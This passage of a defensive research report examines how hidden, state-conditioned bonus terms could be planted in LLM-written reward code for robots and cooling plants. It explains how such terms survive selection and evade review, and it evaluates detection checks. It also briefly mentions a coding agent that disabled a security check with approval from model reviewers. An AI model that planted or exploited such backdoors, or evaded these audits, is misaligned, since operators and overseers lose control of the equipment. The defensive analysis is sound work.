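F also gives no information about states that the evaluation never reaches. Eureka measures F during training, so a trigger common enough for the policy to learn from will usually occur in the evaluation as well. But Eureka averages F over many simulated copies of the robot, so rare harm barely changes the average. Text2Reward's videos are a much smaller sample. If the trigger appears in one episode in 200, someone who watches ten episodes has a 95% chance of missing it.

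Even a hidden term that lowers F can pass selection by chance. When Chang and colleagues retrained policies on Eureka's final rewards, the scores averaged 6.59 with a standard deviation of 0.26 for a running four-legged robot, and 19.24 with a standard deviation of 3.01 for a robot hand. Suppose two candidates are identical except that one has a hidden term that lowers its average score by 2%. If scores from single training runs are normally distributed with these standard deviations, the candidate with the hidden term scores higher than the other 36% of the time for the four-legged robot and 46% of the time for the hand.

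Eureka also seems to score a candidate reward by the highest F reached during training. In the humanoid log, F peaked at 3.79 and was 3.67 at the last reading, and the Eureka paper reports 3.79 as the score. If a policy reached 3.79 and then dropped to 2 as it discovered a hidden bonus, the reward would apparently still score 3.79. An operator who deployed the last version of the policy would get the worse behaviour, though one who kept the best version might avoid the backdoor by accident.

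Four of the loops retrain on the final reward five times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices. This can expose a reward that was selected because of a lucky run. Liu and colleagues found that when they removed parts of MLREF, rewards that scored well during the search often did worse in the final test. However, new seeds don't add new kinds of weather to a plant simulator or new measurements to F, so a hidden term that was neutral before will probably look neutral again.

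Longer final training could even help an attacker. MLREF trains for 3,000 epochs (rounds of learning) during the search and 20,000 at the end. A policy might not discover a rare bonus in the short search runs, so the bonus would not affect which reward MLREF selects. The policy could then learn to collect the bonus in the final run.

### A small inheritance example

A term that doesn't affect F can still spread, because each round starts from the previous winner. Suppose that:

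- the hidden term appears independently in one of the 16 candidates in any round whose starting reward doesn't contain it;
- it has no effect on F, so every candidate is equally likely to win;
- if the starting reward contains it, the next winner does too 90% of the time.

If pₙ is the chance that the winner of round n contains the term, then p₁ = 1/16 and

pₙ₊₁ = 0.9 · pₙ + (1 − pₙ) / 16.

The first part covers inheritance of the term, and the second covers new appearances. The table compares this with a term that appears only in round one, and with a source that the model reads every time and that adds the term to every candidate.

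| Round | Can appear in any round | Appears only in round one | In every candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% | 100% |
| 2 | 11% | 6% | 100% |
| 3 | 16% | 5% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 5% | 100% |
| 5 | 23% | 4% | 100% |

A term that starts in one of 16 candidates therefore reaches the fifth round's winner about 23% of the time. With more rounds, this figure would level off at 38%. Eureka returns the best reward from any round, which may not be the fifth. If every round were equally likely to produce the best reward, the returned reward would contain the term 15% of the time. Later rounds usually score higher, so under the other assumptions the figure would be closer to 23%.

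The last column doesn't depend on F, because there is no clean candidate to select. Tampered simulator code or a compromised model could cause this.

The 90% figure is invented, but it isn't far-fetched. In the pot-lifting example, R2E's Explorer wrote a reward with five components. The Guardian kept all five, and the Evolver kept four and replaced the other. Over the two revisions, components were kept nine times out of ten. This is only one example, though, and these components were useful. A model might be quicker to drop a term with no obvious purpose.

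Prompt wording also affects whether a hidden term enters or stays in the reward. Eureka's prompt gives discarding as one option for a component that hardly changes. R2E's Guardian prompt advises adjusting the scale or threshold of an ineffective component instead of deleting it. If a hidden bonus never took effect because its condition was too rarely met, the Guardian might relax the condition until the bonus took effect. MLREF's prompt for choosing weights recommends considering newly added modules, which would give a new hidden module an early chance to enter the reward.

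### Is the code short enough to check by reading?

An engineer could argue that reward code needs no elaborate check because it is short, readable Python. A neural-network reward can't be checked by reading it, and the Eureka and Text2Reward papers both present readable code as an advantage of their systems.

The reply's strongest point is the time it would take to read every candidate. Gao and colleagues counted about 680 output tokens per candidate, or roughly a page, for Eureka on a simple running task. A full Eureka run has 80 candidates, and RF-Agent's searches on two-handed tasks have 512. At five minutes per candidate, reading them all would take nearly seven hours for Eureka and about 43 hours for RF-Agent. R2E's quickest search took only 46 minutes and cost 0.32 yuan (a few US cents) in model fees, so reading everything would take far longer than producing it.

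To check whether a finished policy learned from a hidden term, a reviewer only has to read the reward that trained it, which is usually one function. A policy trained in stages can have more than one. Ma and colleagues taught a robot hand to spin a pen by first training it to turn the pen to random positions and then training it further on a spinning sequence. They used the same reward in both stages. If the rewards had differed, a reviewer would have needed to read both.

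Recognising a hidden term is harder than finding the right page. R2E's final reward for lifting the pot has six terms, five conditions and more than 20 numerical settings, so one more condition would not stand out.

One of those six terms, `efficiency_bonus`, also has a misleading name. Its comment describes it as a way to discourage unnecessary hand movement after the robot grasps the pot. The code instead gives a bonus whenever the distances between the hands and the handles total less than 0.25, and it doesn't measure movement. So a published reward contains a state-conditioned bonus with an inaccurate description, although there is no reason to think anyone planted it. One of RF-Agent's printed rewards has a similar mistake. Its penalty for jerky movement actually measures how far apart the two hands are.

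If rewards written in good faith contain mistakes like these, reviewers who investigate every mismatch will spend much of their time on false alarms. But if they trust the names and comments instead, they could miss a term that an attacker has labelled just as plausibly.

Strange code can also work well. One of Eureka's rewards for turning an object in a robot hand gives a fingertip full credit when it is more than 0.1 from the object, and less credit at most closer positions. A separate penalty partly offsets this. The reward still scored 1.45, compared with 1 for the expert's reward. Removing the line because it looked odd might have made the robot perform worse.

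There is very little evidence on how well people review reward code. In Eureka, a user caught one of two deletions that GPT-4 had not mentioned, but this is a single case and involved missing terms rather than added ones.

RF-Agent provides some indirect evidence about how well models check reward code. Its model describes each reward before writing the code and again afterwards, because the code may not match the first description. Without the second description, performance fell by 4% on a running task and 17% on a robot-hand task. Without either description, it fell by 20% and 35%. Rereading the code therefore seems to help the search. But the prompt limits the second description to fewer than four sentences on the code's most important ideas, and such a summary could easily omit a small extra term.

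The model estimates how promising each reward is, which could identify rewards that are unlikely to work, but it isn't asked whether they contain anything unnecessary. The same model wrote the rewards, so its estimates would offer no protection if an attacker had compromised the model.

A separate reviewing model would avoid that problem but might still approve a bad change, as the three model reviewers did when a coding agent adopted the rule to turn off a security check. No one appears to have planted terms in reward code and measured how many of them people or models find.

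## Which added checks would find a hidden term?

No single check would find every hidden reward term, but a few easy ones would make simple terms hard to hide. These checks apply to the prompt text, the reward code or the trained policy. Most of the evidence for them comes from related uses, such as auditing controllers that a language model wrote, and not from reward code with planted terms.

### Recording where the text came from

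The first check can run before the model writes anything. Software compares hashes of the loop's saved texts with those of the approved versions. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. The loop saves every prompt, retrieved example, model response and training result, and records each text's hash, who supplied the text and when.

This would catch a doctored copy of the simulator code or a swapped library example. If someone later found a hidden term, the records would also show which other rewards the model had written from the same example. The model could also use the same labels to identify which parts of a prompt are genuine training results. That defence reduced the effect of fake scores on prompt optimisers.

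A hash confirms only that a text hasn't changed since it was approved, so it wouldn't catch a text from an approved supplier that was bad from the start. The records also wouldn't reveal a backdoor in the language model. Keeping them takes few resources because the files are small, though someone has to approve each new version. Vyas and colleagues recommend verifying the supply chain and tracking where models come from, but they did not test either measure.

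### A smaller language for rewards

If the reward language can't express conditions, the model can't write a state-conditioned bonus. The 2023 system Language to Rewards comes close to this. A language model first fills in a template that describes the robot's motion in words. A second step turns the description into calls to reward functions that people wrote in advance, and the reward is the sum of their outputs. In the version that Ma and colleagues built for two-handed tasks, these functions could reward two objects only for being close together, being far apart or having similar orientations, so the model couldn't write a bonus tied to the day of the week.

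The restriction lowers performance. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, Language to Rewards did comparably well on simple tasks such as balancing a pole but much worse on harder ones. It also did worse than Eureka's first round when both systems had tried the same number of rewards. One of its rewards for the running humanoid set a target height, speed and direction, and scored 0.0, no better than training directly on F. One of its kettle rewards succeeded 7% of the time, compared with 11% for the expert's reward.

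The competing system's developers produced these results. They modelled the reward functions on the experts' own terms where they could, which should have helped Language to Rewards. But they also note that its performance depends heavily on how much people tune the templates.

A plant operator could choose a looser restriction that allows conditions only on approved variables. A bonus tied to the chiller flag from the earlier example would fail to compile unless someone had approved the flag. A planted bonus for pumping faster in hot weather would still pass if outdoor temperature was an approved variable.

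### Listing the conditions

Static analysis examines code without running it. It could list every comparison in a reward function, with its variables and thresholds, and a reviewer could check the list against what the owners asked for. Existing pipelines check much less. For example, the pipeline in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) tests whether the code runs and whether its output has the right shape and type.

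The analysis has to recognise several ways of writing a condition. One of Eureka's published rewards uses a function that chooses between two values, and another converts a comparison to 0 or 1 and multiplies by the result. A steep exponential can also switch a reward on over a narrow range without any comparison. Eureka's prompt suggests exponentials for ordinary scaling, so flagging every exponential would flag many rewards that have no hidden term.

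A solver, a program that proves statements about code or finds counterexamples, can check many inputs at once. For each variable that the owners didn't mention, it could search for two states s and s* that differ only in that variable but have different rewards:

R(s, a) ≠ R(s*, a).

If it finds such a pair, the reward depends on the variable. If it proves that no pair exists, the reward contains no bonus tied to that variable. This would catch the bonus for starting a chiller when the flag is present, but it would miss a planted condition on a variable that the owners did mention.

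Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of these methods in *From Language Models to Control Policies*. They had a language model write controllers for a simulated steel-rolling mill, which presses a hot slab thinner in several passes. They then audited 174 controllers with static checks, the Z3 solver and 207 test inputs, which took a median of 0.05 seconds per controller. Z3 proved that all 174 obey three safety rules, including never rolling the steel thinner than its target.

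On a rule about how rolling speed should respond to force, the solver also found counterexamples for two controllers, while the test inputs found none. But it could check only 47 of the 174 controllers against this rule. The rest used operations it couldn't translate, so they were only tested. Reward code for robots does much of its arithmetic on arrays, so it may often be hard to translate too.

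The audit tool itself had faults. A translation error let Z3 "prove" that 63 controllers obeyed one rule, including the best controller, which actually broke it. Another error made 22 safe controllers look unsafe. Siboni and colleagues fixed both errors and recommend testing the verification tools too. They also found that better controllers triggered slightly more warnings because their code was longer, so counting warnings would be a poor way to pick out suspicious rewards.

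### Does the total match the listed components?

The simplest check on a Eureka reward would add up its listed components and compare the sum with the total. This would catch a hidden term that someone added to the total but left off the list, but it would also flag code whose author had hidden nothing.

The showcase reward in Ma and colleagues' paper multiplies its three listed components by 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, then adds them to get the total. Suppose that in some state the rotation reward is 0.8, the distance reward is 0.6 and the spin penalty is 0.1. The unweighted sum is 1.5, while the total is 0.40 + 0.18 − 0.02 = 0.56. The difference of 0.94 comes entirely from the weights.

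A better test works out the weights from the data. It runs the reward on several thousand states and finds the values of w that make the remainder as small as possible overall in

total = w₀ + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + remainder,

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the components and w₀ is a constant. For the showcase reward, the fit recovers 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, with no remainder. Now suppose a reward has an unlisted bonus of 6 that applies in 50 of 10,000 states and is unrelated to the listed components. An ordinary least-squares fit would leave a remainder of about 5.97 in those 50 states and −0.03 in the others. The reviewer could then look for what the 50 states have in common.

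The fit would still leave a remainder for some rewards that have no hidden term. For example, one of Eureka's rewards for turning an object in a robot hand multiplies two components and subtracts a third, and fixed weights can't reproduce a product. The same reward lists its own total as a component. If the test didn't exclude that entry, the fit would give it a weight of 1 and leave no remainder, even if the code contained a hidden term.

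An attacker could also evade the test by putting the bonus inside a listed component. The total would then still match the listed components, though the component might not behave as its name suggests. The test therefore works best against a term that someone added carelessly at the end of the function.

The loop could avoid the need for the fit by having the model write only the components and a table of weights, and having trusted software add up the weighted components. No term could then reach the total without being listed. Rewards that multiply components would have to list the product as a separate component, which is a minor restriction. The reviewer would still have to read each component.

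### Testing the reward on chosen states

Reward code can run without the simulator, so a tester can quickly try it on thousands of made-up states and actions. Testing a program on many unusual inputs is called *fuzzing* and is common in software security. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) examines checkers, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. It found that realistic faults in checkers for mathematics, structured data and code let a learner earn high rewards for wrong answers. It recommends fuzzing checkers before training and comparing strict and permissive versions. None of its examples was a reward for a robot or a plant.

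Random tests are good at finding common conditions. If a condition holds in a fraction p of the samples, the chance that n tests include it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| How often the condition holds | 10,000 tests | 50,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 99.3% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 5% |
| Two independent conditions, each 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.05% |

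Even when a test includes the condition, the tester has to notice that something is wrong, and a reward has no correct answer to compare with. The tester can change only a variable that shouldn't matter and see whether the reward changes, or look for a large remainder in the component test.

Directed search needs far fewer tests than random sampling because it takes the thresholds from the code. If a line contains `outdoor_temp > 35`, the tester tries 34.9, 35 and 35.1 instead of waiting for a random sample to land nearby. If there are several conditions, the tester tries each combination. Five yes-or-no conditions give at most 32 combinations, including any that would almost never come up by chance. For each combination, a solver can find a state that produces it or show that none exists.

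Siboni and colleagues' best controller shows how small the gap between two branches can be. With 3.400015 mm left to remove and a limit of 3.4 mm per pass, it missed its finishing step by 0.000015 mm. From then until the run ended, it kept commanding a pass too small for the mill to carry out. Random tests would very probably miss that gap, but a search around the threshold could find it easily.

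Made-up states can also be physically impossible, such as water flowing through a plant with every pump off. States saved during training avoid this problem, and they should include some that meet the condition of any hidden term the policy learned from. If the condition holds on 0.5% of training steps, 1,000 states drawn at random from the saved ones have a 99.3% chance of including at least one that meets it. The tester should try several actions in each state, since the bonus may depend on an action the policy rarely took. However, this check requires at least one training run first.

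### Comparing the reward with another one

Reviewers could also compare a new reward with one they trust. Two rewards can look very different and still lead to the same behaviour, because one may be a scaled copy of the other or include potential-based shaping. EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, removes shaping and then measures how closely the two rewards rise and fall together. If ρ is the correlation between them, the distance is

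D = √((1 − ρ) / 2),

which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. STARC, or Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of similar measures. It also removes shaping and scale, and a small STARC distance guarantees that optimising one reward loses little under the other.

That guarantee protects less against a hidden term than it seems to, because the attacker wants the average loss to be small. Suppose the chiller bonus of 6 applies in 0.25% of the samples, and the clean reward has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to the bonus. If we ignore the correction for shaping, the correlation between the clean and tampered rewards is about 0.96, which gives a distance of 0.15.

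Rewards without a hidden term can differ much more from each other. Ma and colleagues calculated Eureka's rewards and the experts' for every step of a training run and found that they often correlate only weakly. Two of Eureka's best rewards had negative correlations. On a scale where the expert's reward scores 1, Eureka's reward for turning an object in a robot hand scored 1.45 with a correlation of −0.26, and its reward for opening a cabinet scored 11.98 with a correlation of −0.30.

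A correlation of −0.26 gives a distance of 0.79, more than five times the distance in the chiller example. Any threshold low enough to flag the tampered reward would also flag this successful honest one, so difference alone is poor evidence of tampering. Ma and colleagues suggest that experts' rewards are further from ideal on hard tasks, which leaves more room for a different reward to do better.

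Distance is more useful for comparing two versions of the same reward. If a revision was supposed to change only one weight, a distance of 0.15 in states where that weight has little effect is worth investigating. The tester should also measure distance separately within each condition, because an average over all states hides a difference that appears only in a rare condition.

A second language model could also write the reward again from clean inputs. It would get the owners' original request and a copy of the simulator straight from the developer, but it would not see the library examples or the first reward. The numbers in the two rewards would differ even without a hidden term, so the reviewer would compare which variables and conditions each reward uses. If only one reward uses the chiller flag, the reviewer can investigate why.

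A stronger version is to train a policy on each reward and compare what the two policies do when the condition holds. This requires another training run, and it fails if both language models have the same backdoor. Using models from different suppliers would reduce that risk, though they may have learned from some of the same public text.

### Testing the policy in rare states

Once a policy exists, testers can test it under each condition found in the code. They start the simulator in a state where the condition holds, run the policy and report the fitness score for that condition separately. In the chiller example, the hidden bonus lowers the fitness score by about 0.025 units per step averaged over the year, but by 4.96 on each step when the flag is present. A separate score would therefore show a loss about 200 times as large as the yearly average.

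Siboni and colleagues' best controller passed every safety rule in the audit but failed to finish in 5 of 42 situations outside the range used to develop it. The audit had no rule requiring the controller to make progress, so only running the controller revealed the fault.

If nobody knows the condition, a search program can look for it. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes a method for two-player games. It searches for a series of opponent moves that lowers the tested policy's return, and treats that series as a possible trigger. The search can restart from any point in a game, so the trigger doesn't have to come at the beginning. For a cooling plant, the program could choose the weather and cooling demand instead of an opponent's moves.

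This search needs a score that is independent of the suspect reward. A policy that has learned a hidden bonus earns more of the suspect reward when the trigger is present, so a search using that reward would steer away from the behaviour it should find. The independent score also has to measure the harm. If F covers only energy use, the search won't find a term that wears out pumps without using more energy.

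### Detectors for backdoored policies

Some detectors monitor a policy while it runs and raise an alarm when it behaves unusually. They don't need the reward code, so someone who bought a finished controller can use them. They also apply to backdoors that no reward check could find, such as those in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, which were planted by tampering with the simulator.

*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) fits a statistical model to 20,000 normal runs, then scores each new step by how uncertain the model is about that combination of state and action. High uncertainty means the step is unlike anything in the normal runs. The detector was tested on seven games and measured by AUROC, the chance that a random triggered step gets a higher score than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. PolicyGuard averaged 0.856 when the trigger was a patch on the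 screen and 0.859 when it was an opponent's moves.

Guo and Huang also tested backdoors that were not learned, in which an if-statement switches to a second, harmful policy. Four older detectors dropped to about 0.5 on these, while PolicyGuard stayed above 0.86. A hidden reward term produces a learned backdoor, so the first set of results is more relevant here.

A detector that catches most triggered steps can still raise many false alarms. On a recent attack in two Atari games, PolicyGuard caught 75% and 80% of triggered steps and wrongly flagged about 10% of normal ones. A cooling controller that acts every five minutes takes about 105,000 steps a year, and the chiller flag would be present on about 530 of them. At the 75% detection rate, PolicyGuard would catch about 400 of these and raise about 10,500 false alarms, or 29 a day, so fewer than one alarm in 25 would be real.

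Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, use the policy's action probabilities instead. They calculate a drift score at each step:

drift = ½ · Σ ((p − μ) / σ)²,

where p is the probability the policy gives to an action, μ and σ are that probability's mean and standard deviation in clean runs, and the sum covers all actions. They report that a backdoor shifts these probabilities slightly even when the trigger is absent, so a detector might find it before anyone sets it off. The formula needs a separate probability for each action. That suits on/off switches better than water temperatures.

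*TMT* (2026) describes a detector for robots that follow written instructions using camera images. The detector looks inside the policy's neural network. The researchers fitted it on clean runs of three tasks and tested it on others, against three attacks. The table compares it with whichever of ten other detectors caught the most triggered runs.

| What the backdoor does | Caught by TMT | TMT false alarms | Caught by the best other detector | Its false alarms |
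|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the task fail | 100% | 0.57% | 100% | 0.57% |
| Sends the robot to a different goal | 83.43% | 8.57% | 42.86% | 42.86% |
| Makes the gripper open | 73.6% | 0% | 26% | 0% |

The second attack may be the closest to a well-made hidden term, because the robot moves normally towards the wrong goal. In a small test with two new tasks on a real robot arm, TMT also caught every triggered run of this attack without a false alarm. But part of the detector selects which network layer to watch after it has confirmed a first incident on a familiar task. A plant whose hidden term has never been triggered would have no incident to use for this selection.

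All three detectors need normal runs for comparison, which is a particular problem for hidden reward terms. The triggers in these studies were mostly patches, added objects or an opponent's unusual moves, which normal runs can leave out. A hidden term's trigger may be as ordinary as hot weather. If the normal runs include hot days, the detector learns to treat the planted behaviour as normal. If they don't, it may also flag the way a controller with no hidden term responds to its first hot day.

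Other defences try to repair the policy by reconstructing the trigger and retraining. Vyas and colleagues tested two of them, BIRD and SHINE, in three Atari games. Both restored good play after an older attack, TrojDRL, but neither did after their own attack, which edits the finished policy's weights. In Breakout, the repaired policies scored 275 and 330 after TrojDRL, but 17 and 5 after the newer attack.

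The attacker considered here can't edit weights, but Vyas and colleagues also hid a backdoor in the software that stores training data. They point out that retraining can't remove this backdoor while that software remains in use. Retraining on a reward with a hidden term would likewise teach the policy the same behaviour again, so anyone who finds a backdoor has to check the reward before repairing the policy.

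### Limits that ignore the reward

The last check is a separate program that runs alongside the controller and compares each action with fixed limits. If an action breaks a limit, the program blocks it or returns control to the ordinary rules. The cooling controller that Luo and colleagues tested on real buildings already worked this way. Such limits reduce the harm from a hidden term even if nobody finds it, and they also protect against honest mistakes.

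The limits have to cover the harm itself. In Siboni and colleagues' study of a steel mill, the software kept every action within its allowed range, but the best controller exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times in 81 test cases. A simple hand-written controller exceeded them 4 times. The reward penalised these violations but did not forbid them, and the audit rules covered the controller's settings but not the forces they produced.

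Running an unneeded chiller might not break any safety limit, so the operator could also set a budget, such as a maximum number of extra chiller hours per month, and investigate when the controller exceeds it. A budget reveals waste only after some has occurred, and a tight one could stop the controller from doing its job in an unusual summer. People should write the limits without help from the model that wrote the reward, because a compromised model could leave a gap for its own hidden term.

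### Which checks to adopt first

Run-time limits and saved prompts should come first for any controller that runs real equipment. Many plants already have limits, saved prompts take little storage, and both are useful even without an attacker.

The next checks are on the final reward. Trusted software should add up its components, and a static-analysis program should list its conditions so that an engineer can compare them with the owners' requests. The engineer can then run the policy in the simulator under each condition. A laboratory that uses its policies only in simulation could reasonably stop after these checks.

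An independent rewrite and a second training run make sense when a failure could injure someone or damage expensive equipment, or when the language model or examples came from a source the operator can't verify. A restricted reward language suits operators who repeatedly train similar controllers, since they can reuse the list of approved variables.

For most plants, policy detectors should come last, because they raise false alarms and ordinary weather could be the trigger. The order changes if the supplier won't share the reward code. The buyer then can't run the code checks, so its main options are run-time limits, tests in rare states and a detector.
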